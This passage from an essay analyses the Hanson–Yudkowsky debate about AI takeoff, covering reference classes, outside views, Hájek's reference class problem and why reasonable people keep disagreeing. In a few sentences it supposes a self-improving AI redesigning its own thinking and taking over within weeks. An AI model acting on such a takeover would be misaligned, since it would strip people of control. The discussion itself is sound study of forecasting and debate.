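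Hanson found it unfair that Yudkowsky accused him of trying to end the argument, since he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's ideas. He also thought inside and outside views lay on a continuum, depending on the kind of abstraction used. People nearer the outside end use features that are easy to see and widely known to be useful, while people nearer the inside end use hidden features and longer chains of inference. To him, the main question was how much support each abstraction had.

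After Hanson said that his abstractions were closer to the surface, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could continue the discussion. He proposed listing the events as plain facts, without labels such as "singularity", and seeing how much people could infer from them about AI. Hanson preferred to discuss how reliable each abstraction, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", had been in the past.

Yudkowsky's test is a good one, but neither man's comparison sounds convincing under it without the reasoning he added. Without that reasoning, Hanson's argument is that people began to grow crops, and over several thousand years the population came to double every 900 years instead of every 250,000, so output will double every month when machines can do human work. Yudkowsky's is that a molecule copied itself billions of years ago and its descendants spread over the planet, so a program that can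 rewrite itself will do the same in weeks.

In the same comments, they also argued briefly about meeting aliens. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was to look at earlier contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't equally obvious to extrapolate the trend in those contacts. By that reasoning, if contacts had become more peaceful as technology improved, very advanced aliens should be extremely peaceful.

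The live debate in 2011 included a similar exchange, although its motion already used Hanson's farming and industrial revolutions as the standard of comparison. Hanson said that if AI was like other technologies, people had vast experience of how far one team gets ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky agreed about the experience, but said teams often get very far ahead. Hanson replied that this happens only with narrow technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that intelligence was a single, fairly narrow technology. Hanson again likened intelligence to the many small merits of a city, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine that does a particular job. So even when they shared a reference class, the history of technology, they disagreed about how to describe AI within it.

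They also had different evidence for these descriptions. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common cause. Hanson suggested several other explanations in his summary of the debate. For instance, people with different talents may tend to have children together, so the talents end up in the same families. Yudkowsky called the correlation "pretty weak evidence".

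In 2012 Yudkowsky called farming and industry Hanson's "one true analogy", but Hanson denied that this described his position well. Most of the five reasons he had given after the live debate relied instead on research on innovation, the experience of older AI researchers, and the fact that most successes in AI had come when computers got cheaper.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people stop using the term, which they were by then applying to trend extrapolation, trust in experts and suspicion of strange ideas as well as to reference classes. He thought the evidence for reference classes was leading people to trust these other methods without justification. His advice fits the earlier debate well. Hanson's June 2008 forecast extrapolated from a short series, his appeal to growth economists relied on trust in experts, and taw's argument was close to suspicion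 of strange ideas. Each of these arguments needs its own evidence, and a study of homework provides little for any of them.

### How much the reference class problem explains

Philosophers had long known that one event can belong to many classes. In the nineteenth century, John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. If Englishmen with tuberculosis make up less than a tenth of each group, both figures could be true whether Madeira helps all of them or none of them, so a doctor could not rely on the figures alone to advise such a patient.

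In a 2007 paper titled "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too", the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this difficulty, the *reference class problem*, affects every account of probability that gives people real guidance about what to believe. Many philosophers had thought it affected only those who define probability as a frequency. Hájek proposed treating probability as always relative to a condition. The probability that Madeira will help the man given that he is English can then differ from the probability given that he has tuberculosis, without contradiction. But Hájek conceded that this doesn't settle which probability the man should act on.

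Hanson's and Yudkowsky's forecasts can be consistent because they assume different conditions. Hanson forecast a doubling time if a new growth mode begins, while Yudkowsky forecast a takeover if an AI can redesign its own thinking. The forecasts conflict when someone has to decide how much to worry about a machine that might both start a new growth mode and redesign its own thinking. The usual advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to choose the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. The narrowest class that includes a self-improving AI is self-improving AIs, and there were no statistics on those.

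Yudkowsky still faced this problem when he argued without historical comparisons. In chapter 49 he argued that an AI that takes off at all will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century. A group of fast processors performs about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, which he considered a narrow range. It covers four of the roughly sixty powers of ten between the shortest meaningful time in physics and the age of the universe. If every power of ten is equally likely, the chance of landing in the range is about 7%. If only fifteen are plausible, the chance is 27%. The answer depends largely on how many powers of ten are considered plausible, just as Hanson's forecast depends on the choice of class. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his version of the argument was naive.

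The reference class problem explains why neither man could prove his comparison was right, but it only partly explains the deadlock. Insurers face the same problem whenever they set a price, and they manage because they have enough records to tell which characteristics matter. Hanson and Yudkowsky had only a handful of events. Both counted the arrival of humans, but Hanson saw it as a very slow change in the growth rate, while Yudkowsky saw it as one species taking over the planet.

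Much of Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement was about factual questions that later evidence could help answer, such as whether a mind depends more on a few insights or on a large amount of knowledge. They did not need to agree on a reference class for these questions.

Trust was a separate obstacle. In chapter 52, Yudkowsky described how two reasonable people can keep disagreeing. Suppose you have evidence that you think justifies odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that a hidden coin landed heads. You tell a friend, who then puts the chance of heads at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If she accepted your evidence in full, her own must favour tails by 12 to 1, and you should change your answer to 25%. But if she thought your evidence was worth only 2 to 1, hers favours tails by 6 to 1. Combining that with your own 4 to 1 gives odds of heads of 4 to 6, or 40%. You still disagree, despite having the same evidence,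 because she trusts your judgment less than you do.

In the argument over tested concepts, Hanson discounted Yudkowsky's theory because few others had used it. Yudkowsky thought the discount was too large, and neither could settle the disagreement by repeating the theory.

Their ways of arguing made it harder to find out where they differed. Yudkowsky wrote parables and long sequences of posts, while Hanson wanted a short argument he could criticize, and eventually wrote one on Yudkowsky's behalf. In chapter 51, Hanson described Yudkowsky's view as a story about a few geniuses who create "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent his views "even poorly". Two days later, a month into the main series, he published a list of his beliefs without his reasons, because he thought they both first had to be clear about what his positions were.
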